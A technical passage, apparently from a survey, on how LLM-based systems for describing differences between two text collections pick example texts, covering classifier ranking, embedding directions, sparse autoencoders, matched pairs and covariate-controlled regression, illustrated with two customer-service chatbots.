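In the chatbot logs, billing is an unwanted shortcut, and selection makes it stronger. Billing appears in 70% of one full set and 30% of the other, but it separates the top pools completely. D5's artificial problems test a proposer on similar prompts. In each problem, the two sets differ completely in one respect, such as English against French, while the difference that counts as correct, such as the topic, holds for 60% to 100% of A. Even when the prompt stated the user's goal, GPT-4 with the verifier found the correct difference in only 27% of problems. Without the goal the figure was 15%, partly because the scoring counts the difference in language as wrong, although it is a perfectly good answer when no goal is given.

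The company can tell the proposer to ignore billing by stating the goal, but this doesn't affect the classifier, which never receives the goal. Zhong and colleagues say an advantage of D5 is that it follows the user's goal, while ordinary classifiers pick up any distinguishing feature. But D5 uses such a classifier to choose two of its three pools. To keep billing out of the prompt, the company would have to compare replies to similar questions, for example in matched pairs.

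### Confidence on texts the classifier has already seen

The ranking can also go wrong because the classifier scores the texts it was trained on. A large model can memorise these texts and their labels, and may then be 99% sure about nearly all of them, including replies from A that look just like replies from B. Tiny differences in confidence then decide which texts reach the top 5%, and those differences may depend on how easy each text was to memorise. A classifier that had memorised its training texts would rank them confidently even if A and B were random halves of one collection.

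A remedy is cross-fitting, in which a model never scores a text from its own training data. For the two sets of 1,000 replies, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Divide each set at random into five parts of 200 replies.
2. Train a classifier on four parts of each set, 1,600 replies in total, and use it to score the 400 replies in the remaining parts.
3. Repeat this until each part has had its turn, which takes five classifiers.
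4. Take the ten highest-scoring replies from each part of A, and do the same for B. This gives a top pool of 50 per set without comparing scores from different classifiers.

The procedure takes five training runs instead of one, but it also shows how well a classifier can separate the sets. In the chatbot example, a perfect classifier that used only lists, apologies and billing would classify about 73% of the replies correctly. If a classifier gets 99% on its own training texts and about 73% on new ones, most of the difference comes from memorisation. If it gets 50% on new texts, it has learned nothing that generalises, and the system should use random draws instead.

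Zhong and colleagues took a similar precaution with D5's verifier. They trained it on human ratings from many problems, so they divided the problems into three groups and tested each group with a verifier trained on the other two. They describe no such step for the classifier that selects the examples. A poor selection does less damage than a poor verifier because later checks can still reject a false hypothesis. However, checking a hypothesis on the texts that suggested it can exaggerate the difference.

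### Near-duplicates

Similar texts tend to get similar scores. If chatbot A answers 60 billing complaints with the same stock apology and list of steps, those replies may all get the highest scores. The top 5% could then consist entirely of copies of one message, and 25 examples would give the proposer no more information than one.

People who choose training data for language models face the same problem. They often train a simple classifier to recognise a desired kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles, and keep the texts that score highly. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) warns that this favours the most typical texts and may produce a selection that lacks diversity. The usual remedy is to draw a random number for each text from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small values and a few large ones, and keep the text if its score exceeds one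 minus that number. This keeps most high-scoring texts and a few low-scoring ones.

With the commonly used setting and a distribution that starts at zero, this method would reduce chatbot A's 1,000 replies to a pool of roughly 200. It would keep about two thirds of those that have all three properties and about 3% of those on which the classifier is undecided. In the pool, 90% of replies would contain a list, 93% would be about billing and 55% would apologise. The pool would be about the size of the top 20%, but would include some replies that lack a list or aren't about billing. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* objects that nobody knows how much randomness to add, and that the method guarantees nothing about the resulting mix. The same objection applies to the choice of 5%, 20% and 100%.

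Random selection alone doesn't remove duplicates, since all 60 copies of the stock message would still have the same high probability of staying. D5's word limit helps, although Zhong and colleagues introduced it for another purpose. If the stock message contains a word that chatbot B never uses, D5 can include at most six copies among 25 replies. The 2022 system has no such limit. A simpler fix for either system is to delete near-identical texts before ranking.

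### Differences that the strongest one hides

The top-ranked texts have the most evidence for their set, and most of that evidence may come from one or two strong differences. The 300 replies in A that aren't about billing never reach the top 5% or the top 20%. If chatbot A gives unusually curt answers about deliveries, those answers reach the proposer only through the random draws, which supply a third of the hypotheses. Of the five replies from A in each of those prompts, an average of 1.5 will be about something other than billing, and fewer will be about deliveries.

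The same selection keeps all billing replies out of B's top pools. The sharpest prompts therefore contain chatbot A's answers to questions about bills and chatbot B's answers to other questions. They can't show a difference in how the two handle the same complaint, such as one offering a refund where the other offers a discount.

When one difference completely separates the sets, the ranking no longer helps to find other differences. If all of A were in English and all of B in French, the classifier could classify every text with near certainty from the language alone. The order within each set would then depend on small variations in confidence, and the top 5% might be no better than a random sample for finding differences in tone or topic. Ranking texts along a direction in an embedding space avoids training a classifier, but a strong difference can dominate that ranking too.

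## Texts ranked along a direction in an embedding space

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them, and texts with similar meaning get similar lists. A direction is another list of the same length. To score a text along a direction, a system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Mathematicians call the result the dot product:

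score(x) = d · e(x) = d₁e₁(x) + d₂e₂(x) + … + dₙeₙ(x)

If the direction corresponds to apologising, replies that apologise score higher than other replies. The system can then sort the texts by score and show the proposer some from the top and some from further down. Embeddings take little compute, and each text needs only one, however many directions are used.

### One direction or many

The simplest direction that separates two sets is A's average embedding minus B's. In a simplified version of the two-chatbot example, an embedding has one number per property, which is 1 if the reply has the property and 0 if it doesn't. (Real embeddings spread each property over many numbers.) For lists, apologies and billing, the averages are (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) in A and (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) in B, so the direction is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). These three numbers are the validities of the properties. A billing reply with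 a list and an apology scores 1.0, the same reply without the apology scores 0.8, and a reply with only an apology scores 0.2.

The 126 replies with all three properties are at the top of A's ranking, as they were with the classifier. A simple classifier trained on embeddings also scores texts along a direction, so a single direction combines the strongest differences in the same way.

Several directions can keep the properties apart. Suppose one direction captures apologies alone, and the company ranks all 2,000 replies along it, with A and B mixed together. The 400 replies that apologise come first, 300 from A and 100 from B. Half of them contain a list, compared with 37.5% of the other 1,600, and 60% are about billing, compared with 47.5%. A prompt with ten replies from the top and ten from the rest would then contain, on average:

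| Property of a reply | Among 10 high-scoring | Among 10 low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises to the customer | 10 | 0 |
| Contains a bulleted list | 5 | 3.8 |
| Is about billing | 6 | 4.8 |

Only the apologies stand out. The prompt doesn't need to include which chatbot wrote each reply, because the proposer only describes what the high-scoring replies have in common. A separate calculation can show that A's replies tend to score higher. Billing gets its own direction, prompt and hypothesis, and the company can discard that hypothesis.

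The hard part is finding such directions without knowing the properties in advance.

### Directions fitted to the labels

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, fit several directions at once and turn each one into a hypothesis. Their method can group texts by topic, track changes over time or explain what separates labelled classes. The last of these includes comparing two sets. In that case, the model predicts where a text x comes from with K hypotheses:

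probability that x is from A = σ(w₁h₁(x) + … + w_K h_K(x))

Here h₁(x) is 1 if the first hypothesis is true of x and 0 if it is false, w₁ is the weight of that hypothesis, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Computers usually fit such models by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments to its numbers. A hypothesis is a string of words, though, and words can't change by small amounts. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace each h(x) temporarily with a score d · e(x), whose direction d can. The procedure is as follows:

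1. Start each direction at the embedding of a random text, then fit the directions and the weights by gradient descent.
2. For each direction, draw texts uniformly from the whole collection and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Show the proposer the sorted texts and ask what kinds of text are more likely to appear later in the list.
4. Check each candidate on the texts and compute the Pearson correlation between its yes-or-no answers and the scores. Keep the five candidates with the highest correlations.
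5. Find the hypothesis that the model would miss least, fit a new direction in its place and repeat steps 2 to 4. Keep a new hypothesis only if it improves the model.

Step 4 penalises hypotheses that are too narrow. Suppose five replies score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 along an apology direction. "Apologises" is true of the last two, and its correlation with the scores is 0.94. "Apologises at length" is true only of the last one, and its correlation is 0.77.

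In one application, Zhong and colleagues compared questions where people preferred Llama-3-70B's answer with questions where they preferred Claude-3-Opus's. Llama did better when a question "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it was technical or contained code. The people who run the website that collected the votes had reached the same conclusion by hand.

### What the direction contributes

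Zhong and colleagues tested the method on collections with known properties and measured how well the hypotheses recovered them. Their main measure, F1, combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Precision is the share of texts matching the hypothesis that have the known property, and recall is the share of texts with the property that match the hypothesis.

One variant tried five randomly chosen candidates from the proposer in each round instead of using the directions. Another skipped the refinement in step 5. In plain prompting, the proposer generated hypotheses directly from sample texts.

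| Task | Plain prompting | No directions | No refinement | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping: AG News, 4 topics | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Grouping: DBPedia, 14 topics | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Grouping: New York Times, 9 topics | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Grouping: US bills, 21 topics | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Grouping: Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
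| Change over time: topic | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Change over time: language | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Change over time: location | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Change over time: all of these | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Explaining 20 labelled classes | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The directions helped on every task except AG News, where the scores were equal. Across all tasks, the gains from the directions and from refinement were both statistically significant (p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0002). Refinement usually helped more. On the labelled classes, which come closest to comparing two sets, it added 0.15 and the directions added 0.05.

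The variant without directions also lacked the correlation check in step 4, so some or all of the gain could come from better filtering of the same candidates rather than from better ideas the proposer had because the texts were sorted. A cleaner test would keep the correlation check and shuffle the texts.

Another test replaced the embeddings with codes that give each text its own slot, so that no text resembles any other. Average F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.50 on grouping and from 0.64 to 0.58 on change over time, but only from 0.73 to 0.72 on the labelled classes. Discovering which texts belong together requires information about which ones are similar, and labels already supply much of it. The test covered only 20 classes of news articles, but it suggests that embeddings may add less when the user has already divided the texts into A and B. A second ordinary embedding model scored 0.60, 0.61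 and 0.73 on the same three kinds of task, so changing the embedding model affected the scores less than removing embeddings did.

For the tasks about change over time, Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the texts' dates. This lowered average F1 from 0.64 to 0.47, so the directions had evidently captured trends as well as topics.

Some directions covered more than one property. In DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, the method returned "a specific species of plant or animal" for the known topics "plant" and "animal". It also returned "music" for the topic "artist". Other hypotheses overlapped in meaning. The method is also slow because the verifier has to check every candidate on every text. For one set of 1,024 chatbot queries, this took about 100,000 model calls.

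### Directions learned without labels

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) learn the directions before they look at the labels. Their method, HypotheSAEs, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns each embedding into a list of features and then tries to rebuild the embedding from it. Only a few features can be active for each text, which tends to make each feature correspond to something a person would recognise, such as prices or food poisoning.

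Each feature has its own direction. The network scores a text along every direction, with a constant shift, then keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest, and any negative ones, to zero. The resulting values are the features' activations. Movva and colleagues used 1,024 features for Yelp restaurant reviews, with up to 32 active per review. Features tend to be more specific when the network has more of them. For example, a network with 16 features might have one for any mention of price, while one with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices.

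The labels come in at the next step, which selects the features that best predict them. Movva and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for every non-zero weight:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the label of text i, zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on that text, and βⱼ is the feature's weight. For two sets, a loss for yes-or-no labels replaces the squared error. A larger λ pushes more weights to zero. To get 20 hypotheses, the system searches for a λ that leaves exactly 20 features with nonzero weights.

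A language model reads texts only after the features have been selected. For each selected feature, GPT-4o receives ten texts with high activations and ten with low ones and describes what the first ten have and the others lack. It does this three times with different samples. GPT-4o-mini then checks each description on 100 high-activation and 100 low-activation texts, and the system keeps the description with the highest F1 score.

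The low texts are ones on which the feature is weakly active, normally those in the bottom tenth of its activations above zero. Movva and colleagues describe them as hard negatives, meaning texts that resemble the high ones but lack the property. If the high texts are complaints about a restaurant's billing, for example, a hard negative might be a complaint about something else at the restaurant. The proposer then can't use "complains about the restaurant" to describe the difference, because it fits both groups.

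### How much a poor description costs

A feature can predict the labels well while its description predicts them badly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. They measure a property by its separation S, the average label of texts that have it minus the average label of texts that don't. For labels between 0 and 1, S changes by at most

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the property and with the feature inactive)

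when the description takes the place of the feature. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.40, and both it and its description apply to 20% of texts. If precision and recall are 0.90, δ is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, so the description's separation is at least 0.275. If they are 0.79, the guarantee falls to about 0.14.

Separation measures how strongly a property indicates that a text comes from A, and it differs from the property's validity V. For sets of equal size, S = V/(4q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all texts that have the property. In the chatbot example, lists have a separation of 0.42 and apologies 0.31, but the invented refund rules have 0.51 because all the replies that contain them come from A. Lasso would still be slow to select a feature for these rules. They appear in only 20 of the 2,000 replies, so the feature would explain about 1% of the variation in the labels, compared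 with 17% for lists.

Such a feature might not exist. The embedding model, like the classifier, has no access to the refund policy, so it may give true and false rules nearly the same embedding. A feature for refunds in general would be active on 100 replies from each chatbot, so keeping it wouldn't help Lasso tell the chatbots apart.

Descriptions of the same feature can differ greatly. Movva and colleagues generated ten for each of the 20 selected Yelp features, drawing new texts each time. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best description of a feature and 0.53 for the worst. The 20 best descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the 20 worst explained 61%. One feature's best description was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds". Its worst was about the restaurant responding to complaints in general and had no significant relation to the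 ratings. Some of this spread comes from randomness in GPT-4o's answers rather than from the choice of texts.

### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam is the method from *Explaining Datasets in Words*. BERTopic groups texts with similar embeddings into topics. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and later returns to examples that the model's hypotheses predicted incorrectly.

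In the tests with known answers, a text counted as positive if it belonged to any of the 5 or 15 most common topics in a collection, so a single direction would have blended several unrelated subjects. The real tasks were to explain which headline gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant gets and which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per real task, and Movva and colleagues counted how many remained significant when they put all 20 into one regression on new texts.

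| Measure | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Wikipedia, 5 topics | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1, Wikipedia, 15 topics | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| F1, US bills, 5 topics | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Significant hypotheses, headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant hypotheses, Yelp | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Significant hypotheses, Congress | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
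| Cost of the Congress run | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs costs less because it discards most features by regression before a language model describes any, while NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to check hypotheses on every training text. To keep these two methods affordable, Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 training texts, fewer than HypotheSAEs used on the Yelp and Congress datasets.

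Using many directions gave better results than using a few, but the methods also differ in how they find, describe and test their hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't show which texts a proposer should read. The count of significant hypotheses also overstates their variety, since five of the 15 for Yelp are complaints about the staff in slightly different words. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans held the majority and managed the schedule. The phrase predicts party well but reveals little about what Republicans believe, so the user still has to watch for confounders.

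Information can also be lost before any descriptions are written. On headlines, the features predicted clicks worse than the original embeddings did, with an AUROC 0.08 lower. A larger network didn't help, perhaps because about 14,000 headlines were too few to train it.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder trained on an outside collection instead of the user's own texts. It treats all the autoencoder's features as hypotheses and tests them together using formal statistics. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* also uses such features to compare chatbots, and reports that Grok 4 takes more care than other leading models to state its assumptions.

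Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some other uses, and many researchers doubt their value. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* that these networks may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. They are defending their own method, though the results on headlines support them.

### The extremes or the whole range

Zhong and colleagues show the proposer texts from the whole ranking, while Movva and colleagues show it two separate groups of texts. Either choice can lead the proposer to a wrong description.

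As in the classifier's top pools, the highest-ranked texts tend to share more than one property, so the proposer may suggest something too narrow, such as "apologises at length for a double charge". When Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o Wikipedia texts from the top tenth of a feature's activations, it described a feature for European leaders as "articles about Napoleon". They widened the range to the top fifth for Wikipedia and headlines and to the top half for the bills, but kept the top tenth for the much larger Yelp and Congress collections. They acknowledge that choosing the range requires judgement, because how specific a hypothesis should be depends on what the user wants.

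Texts from the middle of the ranking can correct the error. A short "sorry about that" there indicates that the property covers more than long apologies, and a reply just below it that expresses sympathy without apologising indicates that sympathy alone is not enough.

Uniform draws from the whole ranking work badly for rare properties, as random samples do, because few of the drawn texts have the property. On Yelp, at most 32 of the 1,024 features are active in a review, so the average feature is active in about 3% of reviews. In a sorted list of 20 random reviews, it would be active in only 0.6 reviews on average. For Congress, with 32 active features out of 4,096, the figure is 0.16. The proposer would then receive a sorted list in which nearly every text scores zero. Drawing only from texts with activations above zero avoids this.

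Movva and colleagues tested several ways of presenting the texts on 100 Yelp features:

| Change from the standard prompt | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| One sorted list with scores, in place of two groups | −0.06 |
| The highest-scoring texts and random texts | No significant effect |
| 10 texts in total, in place of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 texts in total, in place of 20 | No effect |
| One candidate description, in place of three | −0.04 |
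| Five candidate descriptions, in place of three | +0.01 |

The first result counts against the sorted prompt of Zhong and colleagues, but the test favoured the two groups. F1 here measures how well a description separates the top tenth of a feature's activations from the bottom tenth of those above zero, the same bands that the two groups come from. It excludes the middle 80%, so a description can put the boundary in the wrong place there without lowering its F1, and the test misses any advantage a sorted list has in showing where the boundary should be. Correlation over the whole range, which Zhong and colleagues use as a filter, would be a fairer measure for this comparison.

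In the second row, descriptions based on the highest-scoring texts and random ones had higher precision and lower recall, which means they were narrower. That prompt changed both groups of texts at once. Random texts are easy to tell apart from the top ones, so on their own they should allow broader descriptions, but the highest-scoring texts encourage narrower ones, and this second effect seems to have been stronger. Movva and colleagues chose the wider top band with weakly active texts for their experiments, but their published code uses the highest-scoring texts and random ones by default, so anyone who runs it unchanged should expect rather specific hypotheses.

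Hard negatives can make descriptions too narrow. If a weakly active reply contains a brief apology, the prompt still presents it as a text without the property, which may push the proposer from "apologises" towards "apologises profusely". A sensible compromise would be to draw the high group from a wide band and include both weakly active and inactive texts in the low group. Checking the descriptions on texts from the whole range would then catch any that are still too narrow. Neither team tested this combination.

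### Finding differences without a proposer

If a system can find the important directions statistically, it may not need a language model to read examples at all. *CCDiff* (Bisht, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) takes this approach with pictures. It starts with a pool of candidate concepts, drawn from a vocabulary for the subject or from a lightweight captioning model, and filters the pool to get the concepts specific to each set.

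CCDiff then adapts canonical correlation analysis, a method for finding the directions along which two groups of measurements vary together most closely. CCDiff instead looks for directions with low correlation and treats these as differences between the sets. It ranks the concepts by a score that balances low correlation with how well each concept represents its own set.

Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff performs as well as or better than earlier methods based on language models, both on VisDiffBench, the test collection that Dunlap and colleagues built for VisDiff, and in further tests that include chest X-rays. CCDiff runs more than twice as fast, and its core search uses no language-model tokens.

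Without a proposer, there is no need to choose examples for a prompt, but CCDiff can only return concepts from its pool. VisDiffBench is a favourable test because its known differences are short phrases that a general vocabulary or a caption is likely to contain. For the two chatbots, a vocabulary of customer-service terms would probably include lists, apologies and billing, but nobody would think to add a refund rule that the company doesn't have. Candidates taken from captions depend less on what people thought of beforehand. However, if the model captions only some of the pictures, someone still has to choose which ones.

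## Closely matched pairs of texts

A system can also pair each text it chooses from A with a similar text from B. In a hard pair, the two texts are alike in most respects, so the proposer has few differences to describe. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) traces the idea to Winston's work on "near misses", which predates language models. Near misses are examples that fall into a different class because they lack only a few properties.

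### How a close pair narrows the answers

Suppose a reply from A has d properties that the reply next to it from B lacks. The proposer could explain the difference with any one or more of these properties, which gives 2^d − 1 possible descriptions. That is 1,023 descriptions when d is 10, but only 3 when d is 2.

In the example of the two chatbots, 56% of random pairs of replies differ in whether they contain a list, 58% in whether they are about billing, and 34% in whether they apologise. Only 16% of random pairs differ in the list but not in the other two ways. If the company pairs replies so that both or neither are about billing, that share rises to 37%. In six out of seven of those pairs, the reply with the list comes from A.

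### Ways to build pairs

Giving both chatbots the same prompt produces the most closely matched pairs, because the customer's question is then identical. Jiang and colleagues use such pairs in a baseline much like the pair-by-pair method that Kempf and colleagues tested. The baseline can also compare one model's reply with the replies of several other models at once.

When the texts already exist, the user can match them on a known variable, such as topic, product or month. Matching requires a label for every text and balances only the variables the user thought of.

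Embeddings make it possible to match texts without labels, by pairing each text in A with its nearest neighbour in B. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes such methods in terms of two choices, how to represent a text and how to measure distance, and compares combinations of them using human ratings of the matches. It also warns against the common shortcut of matching on the propensity score (here, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text comes from A). Texts with equal scores may have little in common. In the chatbot example, if neither reply apologises, a reply about a late delivery that includes a list has a 50% probability of coming from A, and a billing reply without a list has a 48% probability. The scores nearly match, but the replies differ in both topic and format.

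### A nearest-neighbour procedure

A simple version, with a distance limit and no reuse of texts, works as follows:

1. Decide what the two texts in a pair should have in common, and embed only that part. For the chatbots, this could be the customer's question.
2. Compute the distance between every embedding from A and every embedding from B. A common measure is one minus the cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both embeddings to length 1.
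3. Take the closest pair and remove both texts from further matching.
4. Repeat step 3 until the closest remaining pair is further apart than the limit.
5. Draw about 20 pairs at random from the result and show them to the proposer side by side.

For two sets of 1,000 replies, step 2 requires calculating a million distances, which a computer can do in seconds. To set the limit, the user can read pairs at increasing distances and stop where the two questions are no longer about the same problem.

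The ban on reuse prevents a typical reply in B from appearing in dozens of pairs, but it also means that the order of matching matters. Suppose a₁ is at distance 0.10 from b₁ and 0.12 from b₂, while a₂ is at 0.15 from b₁ and 0.40 from b₂. With a limit of 0.20, the procedure pairs a₁ with b₁ and leaves a₂ unmatched. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ would have kept all four texts. Algorithms that optimise all the pairs together avoid this problem, but a proposer needs so few pairs that the simple version is usually good enough.

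### Matching the chatbots' replies on billing

Chatbot A has 700 billing replies and 300 others, while chatbot B has 300 billing replies and 700 others. Matching on billing therefore gives 300 billing pairs and 300 other pairs. If the company chooses the replies at random within each group, the 600 pairs have this make-up on average:

| Property of a reply | All replies (A / B) | Matched pairs (A / B) |
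|---|---|---|
| Contains a bulleted list | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% |
| Apologises to the customer | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |
| Is about billing | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% |
| States an invented refund rule | 2% / 0% | 1.4% / 0% |

The two sides no longer differ in billing but still differ in lists and apologies. The invented refund rules become slightly rarer because the matching leaves out 400 of A's billing replies. Matching can't bring out a rare property unless the pairs come from the part of the data where it occurs.

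Lists keep their rates because, within each set, they are equally common in billing replies and other replies. Matching makes more difference when list use depends on the topic. Suppose both chatbots put a list in 80% of billing replies and 20% of others. Over all replies, 62% of A's and 38% of B's would contain a list, a validity of 0.24, even though both chatbots use lists equally often for the same kind of reply. In the matched pairs, both rates would be 50%.

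However, a verifier that reads the full sets would give "contains a bulleted list" a score of 0.24. The proposer could suggest that hypothesis by chance or by guessing from the goal, and it would then rank high. A company that wants to exclude the effect of billing therefore has to verify hypotheses on matched replies too.

### VisDiff's comparison of two Stable Diffusion versions

Dunlap and colleagues used pairs in one application of VisDiff, comparing versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts. Both versions made pictures for the same 1,634 prompts from PartiPrompts and 10,000 from DiffusionDB. The researchers used the PartiPrompts pictures to propose differences and the DiffusionDB pictures to test whether those differences also appeared with new prompts.

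They changed the sampling so that the pictures from the two versions shared the same prompts, and they showed the proposer these prompts with the captions. For the prompt "red apples on a tree with green leaves", one caption described nine red apples and the other described red and green apples of different sizes. They used the captioning model that writes longer captions to get more detail. They asked the proposer for differences that would identify which version had made a picture from an unseen prompt.

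The top five differences, reworded here, were all more true of version 2 and had these AUROC scores:

| What version 2 shows more often | AUROC on PartiPrompts | AUROC on DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, vivid colours | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Lively, colourful collages | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shiny surfaces that reflect light | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Colours that contrast sharply | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Framed art, or art on a stand | 0.64 | 0.66 |

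No score changed by more than 0.02 on the new prompts, so the differences don't depend on the particular requests in PartiPrompts. Dunlap and colleagues also checked two of these differences without CLIP. Average colour saturation was about 2% higher in version 2 on PartiPrompts (112.61 against 110.45) and about 5% higher on DiffusionDB (97.96 against 93.49). An edge detector found long white lines, a sign of a border, in 13.6% of version 2's DiffusionDB pictures and 5.4% of version 1's.

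The white borders were previously unknown, and their validity as measured by the edge detector is only 0.08. In random samples of 20 pictures per version, about three from version 2 and one from version 1 would have such lines. Showing the prompt may have helped, because if the user asked for apples and the caption mentions a frame, the proposer can tell that the frame came from the model.

Dunlap and colleagues don't compare this design with unpaired sampling. Both versions received the same prompts, so unpaired random samples would also have the same mix of subjects on average. Pairing removes chance imbalances. If half of the prompts ask for people, two separate random samples of 20 differ by at least four such prompts in about 27% of draws, while paired samples never differ.

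### Comparing texts within subgroups

Matching and regression can both hold a known variable constant. In an education working paper, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) add regression control to HypotheSAEs, the system by Movva and colleagues that uses sparse autoencoders. Their method selects the features a language model describes, not the sample texts in its prompt. The model then reads texts with high activations and texts with none, which are not matched.

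They cite an earlier finding about US politics to show why this matters. Mentions of national parks help predict a politician's party, even though parks are not a partisan issue, because public land is unevenly distributed across the states.

In Xu and colleagues' method, the researcher first names a covariate, a known variable such as topic or period. The method then uses one of two variants of Lasso, the regression HypotheSAEs uses to pick features.

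Interaction-lasso adds the product of every feature and every covariate to the regression. If c is 1 for texts from before 2011 and 0 for later ones, feature z contributes

βz + γcz

to the prediction. With β = −1 and γ = 2, the feature points to A before 2011 (−1 + 2 = 1) and to B afterwards (−1). The method ranks each feature by the larger of |β| and |γ|, so it can select a feature whose effects cancel out over the whole collection.

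Demeaned-reweighted-lasso groups texts that share the same covariate values, then subtracts the group average from each feature and label. In the chatbot example, a feature that equals 1 for every billing reply and 0 for every other reply becomes 0 everywhere, so the regression can't select it. The regression can still select a list feature because the use of lists varies within each group. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups, which keeps large groups from determining the result.

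Xu and colleagues tested both variants on summaries of bills from the US Congress. In one test, A and B covered the same six topics, but with a different subtopic in each set. For health, A had bills on mental health and B had bills on the drug industry. Three of the topics were about social policy, and only their differences counted as correct. The covariates marked these topics but didn't show which subtopic belonged to which set. In the hardest version, social policy made up 20% of A and 80% of B.

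In another test, five subtopics appeared in A before 2011 and in B afterwards, and five others did the reverse. The table gives the average similarity between the hypotheses and the known differences. GPT-4.1 scored a match as 1, a related description as 0.5 and a different one as 0.

| Method | Social policy 50% of A | 35% of A | 20% of A | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
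| Interaction-lasso | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Demeaned-reweighted-lasso | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| The same without reweighting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Direct prompting | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Direct prompting with covariate labels | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 20 texts in arbitrary halves | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 20 texts from the exact contrast | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

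Each variant works only for the problem it was designed for. Demeaned-reweighted-lasso assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group, so it fails when the direction reverses between groups. Interaction-lasso handles the reversal but does worse than ordinary Lasso on the other test, probably because it adds many features that are almost always zero. Ordinary Lasso's scores of 0.38 and 0.39 also call for caution, because a language model gets about the same scores when the texts are split arbitrarily into halves.

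The last rows are the most relevant to choosing examples. Direct prompting gave the proposer up to 100 random texts per set, and adding each text's covariate values made almost no difference. Neither longer prompts nor a newer model, GPT-5.4, helped consistently. In the final row, the language model read 20 texts from the two sides of one known contrast. On the social-policy tests, all 20 were about the same topic and differed in subtopic, so they were effectively a matched sample.

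This suggests that matched examples help far more than labels, but the comparison isn't fair. The model in the last row had to describe only one difference at a time, and Xu and colleagues had already told the system where to find it. Direct prompting also got no credit for correctly describing differences outside social policy. A better test would match random texts by topic without using the known answer.

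The two real collections were speeches from the US Congress in 2005–07 and transcripts of mathematics lessons. For the speeches, Xu and colleagues compared the parties, with a covariate for whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure. For the lessons, they compared good and poor handling of students' mistakes, with classroom behaviour management as the covariate. Ordinary Lasso and demeaned-reweighted-lasso each produced ten hypotheses per collection, and two specialists per collection rated the hypotheses' helpfulness from 1 to 5.

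Most of the hypotheses appeared in both lists. The five that only demeaned-reweighted-lasso found had an average rating of 3.10, compared with 2.50 for the five that only ordinary Lasso found. One of the first five was that the teacher has students explain concepts to one another in small groups, whereas ordinary Lasso had found instructions for handing out papers and putting materials away. With only ten hypotheses and four raters, this is weak evidence for a general improvement.

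Requests for unanimous consent, which Movva and colleagues found to be the strongest sign of a Republican speech, remained in both lists for Congress. The covariate for procedure removes only the difference in how often each party's speeches discuss policy. If Republicans make more of these requests within procedural speeches, the requests still predict party there.

Controlling for one variable leaves all the others uncontrolled. Xu and colleagues note that their methods can't identify which covariates matter or correct for ones the researcher omits. But very detailed covariates leave too few texts in each group. Both limits also apply to matched pairs.

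### What the theory of contrastive examples proves

In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) calculate how many examples a learner needs when each comes with a contrasting one. The learner chooses an example and receives its correct label and, in their main model, the closest example with the opposite label.

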